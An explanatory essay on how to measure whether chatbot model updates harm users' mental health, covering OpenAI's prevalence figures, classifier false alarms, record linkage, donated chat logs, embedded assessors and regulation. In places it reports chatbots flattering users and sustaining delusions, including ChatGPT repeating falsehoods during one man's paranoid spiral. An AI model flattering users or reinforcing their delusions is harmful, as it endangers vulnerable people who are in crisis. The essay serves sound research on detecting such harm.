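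Conversations and medical records miss different people. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. But Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and kept them from her therapist, so they could not have appeared in the therapist's notes.

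Surveys can pick up changes that appear in neither source. Morrin suggests asking people straight after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept. These answers could change within the few days that the April 2025 update was live. But people in a crisis may be the least likely to answer.

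Deaths are the hardest outcome to attribute to one model version. Morrin describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health. OpenAI was revising GPT-4o every few months, so even a complete log of such a case may span several versions.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column uses the conversions in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, based on 800 million weekly users.

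| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, reviewed them with outside experts and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

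These weekly shares don't measure how many people are affected over a year. For signs of psychosis or mania, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6%, if different people did each week.

OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might "change materially", and did not publish the error rates needed to correct them. Those error rates matter because the percentages are so small. Even if no user had signs of psychosis or mania, a system that wrongly flagged 7 users in every 10,000 would produce the 0.07% figure.

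Clinicians did check part of the work, by judging whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of answers at random, they would agree on 58%. OpenAI gave no corresponding figure for how often clinicians agreed that a user was at risk.

Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year, which could show whether the harms had become less common. No newer estimates of these three problems across all users appear to be public. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the earlier ones. It could solve this by also applying any new method to a sample of conversations from 2025.

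### Why most flagged users may not be at risk

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.1% of users are truly at risk, and a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users, it would give these results:

| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
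| Not flagged | 200 | 998,001 | 998,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 1,799 flagged users, or about 44%, are true cases. People without the problem outnumber people with it 999 to 1, so even a classifier that is rarely wrong flags many of them by mistake.

The flagged share is 0.18%, nearly double the true 0.1%. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct it:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

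The false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, here 0.1%. The formula gives (0.0018 − 0.001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.001), or 0.1%.

The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. Suppose the company estimates that rate by running the classifier on 10,000 people known not to be at risk, and it flags 10 of them. Allowing for chance, the real false alarm rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The true share of users at risk could then be from zero to about 0.16%.

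False alarms also make real changes look smaller. If an update raised the number of people at risk by 10%, the number of flagged users would rise by only about 4%, because the 999 false alarms would hardly change. Sample-size calculations for a staged rollout would therefore underestimate the number of users needed if they treated every flag as a true case.

With 800 million users, this classifier would flag 1.4 million people a week, too many for reviewers to read every flagged conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A random sample of a few thousand flagged users is enough to estimate the share who are true cases. Estimating how many cases the classifier misses takes far more reading, because only about one unflagged user in 5,000 is a missed case. Reviewers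 can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

### When the measurement changes along with the model

A new model can change how people write, which can change the number of flags without changing anyone's risk. The table continues the same example.

| What changes | Flagged users per million | Apparent change |
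|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,799 | |
| 10% more people are at risk | 1,879 | +4% |
| People at risk write more openly, so sensitivity rises to 90% | 1,899 | +6% |
| More people write dark fiction, so false alarms rise to 0.15% | 2,299 | +28% |
| A new classifier cuts false alarms to 0.05% | 1,300 | −28% |

The largest apparent changes are in rows where nobody's risk changed. A company that released a new model together with the improved classifier in the last row could report a 28% fall in distress even if the model had not helped its users.

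Longer conversations can have a similar effect. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and someone who sends 20 has about a 0.2% chance. An update will therefore raise or lower the share of users flagged if it changes how many messages people send.

To avoid these errors, the company should run the same classifier on conversations from before and after the update. Clinicians should then read random samples from both periods, without knowing which version produced them, to check whether the classifier's error rates have changed. If the classifier reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, the company should repeat the analysis without the replies. Otherwise a model that mentions crisis lines more often could appear to have more users in crisis.

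A test of the model's answers can also exaggerate how much a new version has improved. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 version of GPT-5 met its standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. If two models were equally good but failed in different situations, a test built from the old model's failures would make the new one look much better. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable answers in these conversations fell by 65% in actual use, which is better evidence that the model improved. But like a replay test, this estimate does not show how many users were better off.

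### Linking company and health records

A company knows which version it assigned to each account and what the user wrote. Hospitals and health insurers know who was admitted and when. Almost nobody holds both kinds of record, and it would be alarming if a chatbot company could freely look up its users' medical histories. Linkage offers a safer way to combine them:

1. The company replaces each consenting user's name and other identifying details with a code, and sends the code and the assigned versions to a trusted third party.
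2. The health service sends the same code for each patient, with the dates of relevant events.
3. The third party matches the codes and lets researchers analyse the combined records in a secure system, from which they can take only summary results.

For a randomised holdback, researchers may need the third party to provide only the number of people in each group and the number in each who went to hospital. Morrin recommends linking donated transcripts to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in a similar way, with strict access controls and identifying details stored separately.

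Differences in who consents can distort the comparison between versions. Suppose 100 users on each version go to hospital, but news coverage of the new version makes its users more likely to agree to have their records linked. If 40% of the hospitalised users on the new version agree and only 20% of those on the old one do, researchers will count 40 cases against 20 and wrongly conclude that the new version doubled the risk. Asking for consent before the update prevents this, because nobody yet knows which version they will get or how they will fare. The people who agree may still differ from other users, so the result may not apply to everyone.

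Errors in matching accounts to medical records usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have 10 and 20 admissions per 10,000 people. If a fifth of accounts are linked to a random person's record, the rates become 11 and 19, and a doubling looks like a 73% rise. Shared accounts and false birth dates make these errors more likely.

Privacy protection can also hide rare harms. Some systems withhold any count below 10, which could remove the small high-risk groups that matter most. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the results so that no one can tell whether a particular person is in the data. With a strict setting, the noise might typically shift each count by about 14. That would barely affect a comparison of 1,200 admissions with 1,000, but it would hide the difference between 12 and 6.

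Researchers can start with patients instead of user accounts. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a planned study by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, lists three possibilities: heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, trigger it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make people already predisposed to it fall ill sooner or more severely. Sarma compares the first possibility to the many showers a patient might take when becoming manic, which do not cause the mania.

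Dated logs could help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether heavy use or symptoms came first. A study of patients alone cannot measure how risky chatbots are, because it leaves out the users who stayed well. Its data could still support a self-controlled case series if the logs include the model version and patients were exposed to the update at different times.

### Donated chat logs

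Users can usually obtain their own conversations, so researchers can study donated logs without the company's help. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, says that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. If that is true more widely, a study restricted to people who use chatbots for therapy would miss most cases.

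Brisson acknowledges that the collection has a selection bias, because people choose to submit their stories. Most cases involve ChatGPT, but it has so many users that we would expect this even if every chatbot were equally risky. People who recovered and blame the chatbot are probably more likely to donate than people who are still deluded or who blame something else. Publicity about an update could also bring in more logs from the days when it was live.

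Donated logs are much better for studying how a spiral develops. Mills Rodrigo describes two studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which found evidence that users and chatbots both contribute to delusions. A user may start a delusion, and the chatbot can keep it going. Because the studies included so few people, all of whom had come to harm, they cannot show how often similar conversations end well.

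Reading even one complete chat log can correct an incomplete account. A man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the complete chats and found previously unknown details, including repeated falsehoods from the chatbot. The dates in such a log could also show whether the spiral began before or after an update.

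### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work with internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

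These arrangements could in principle give independent researchers access to version records and flagged conversations, but they were announced for other purposes. OpenAI's assessors are to examine the model's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Reviewing those tests won't reveal how many users a manipulative model hurt. Outside proposals have a similar focus. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with alignment and with how companies monitor and secure the AI agents they use internally.

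This access is also limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

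The need to protect information from competitors would hardly justify hiding the number of crises on each version, since a competitor could learn little from it about how to build a model. But a company facing lawsuits has other reasons to keep such numbers private. An agreement to study user harm should therefore guarantee that the assessors can publish the counts for each version, whatever they turn out to be.

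### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records it would not share voluntarily. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other, a family might obtain records of which model versions a relative used and the results of internal tests. But courts often keep such material confidential, and one person's records cannot establish a rate of harm.

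Discovery can also deter people from suing. Platformer reports that OpenAI asked the parents of a teenager who died by suicide for a list of everyone at the memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. If such demands keep some families from suing, the cases that reach court will be even less representative.

State governments are better placed to ask for data on all users. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety. For research on updates, the most useful data to request would be daily counts of users and flagged conversations on each model version, along with the error rates of the classifier that flags them.

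Some states are also introducing routine reporting. California's companion chatbot law took effect at the start of 2026. From July 2027, companies covered by the law must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. Mills Rodrigo notes that New York's similar law lacks such reporting requirements.

A yearly total is too coarse to reveal the effect of a four-day update, and referrals are a misleading measure of harm because a safer model may make more of them. Suppose 1,000 users are suicidal in each of two years. If the old model refers half of them to a crisis service and a safer one refers 90%, reported referrals rise from 500 to 900. Regulators would also need to know how many users showed signs of crisis.

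The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, including deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system directly or indirectly caused. A company can report only the incidents it learns about, and it has to judge whether its model contributed, so these reports will have many of the weaknesses of drug side-effect reports, including the lack of a count of how many people were exposed.

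Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to mental well-being. It applies only to services the European Commission has designated, so researchers' access to ChatGPT's records depends on whether it is designated and which of its features are covered. Companies may also resist sharing data. Platformer reported in October 2025 that the EU had accused Meta and TikTok of failing to give researchers the access the law requires.

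A successful request would supply data on exposure but not on health outcomes, so researchers would need to combine it with health records such as the French insurance data used in the Levothyrox study. If they weren't permitted to link individuals' records, they could still compare daily hospital visits across regions with different levels of chatbot use.
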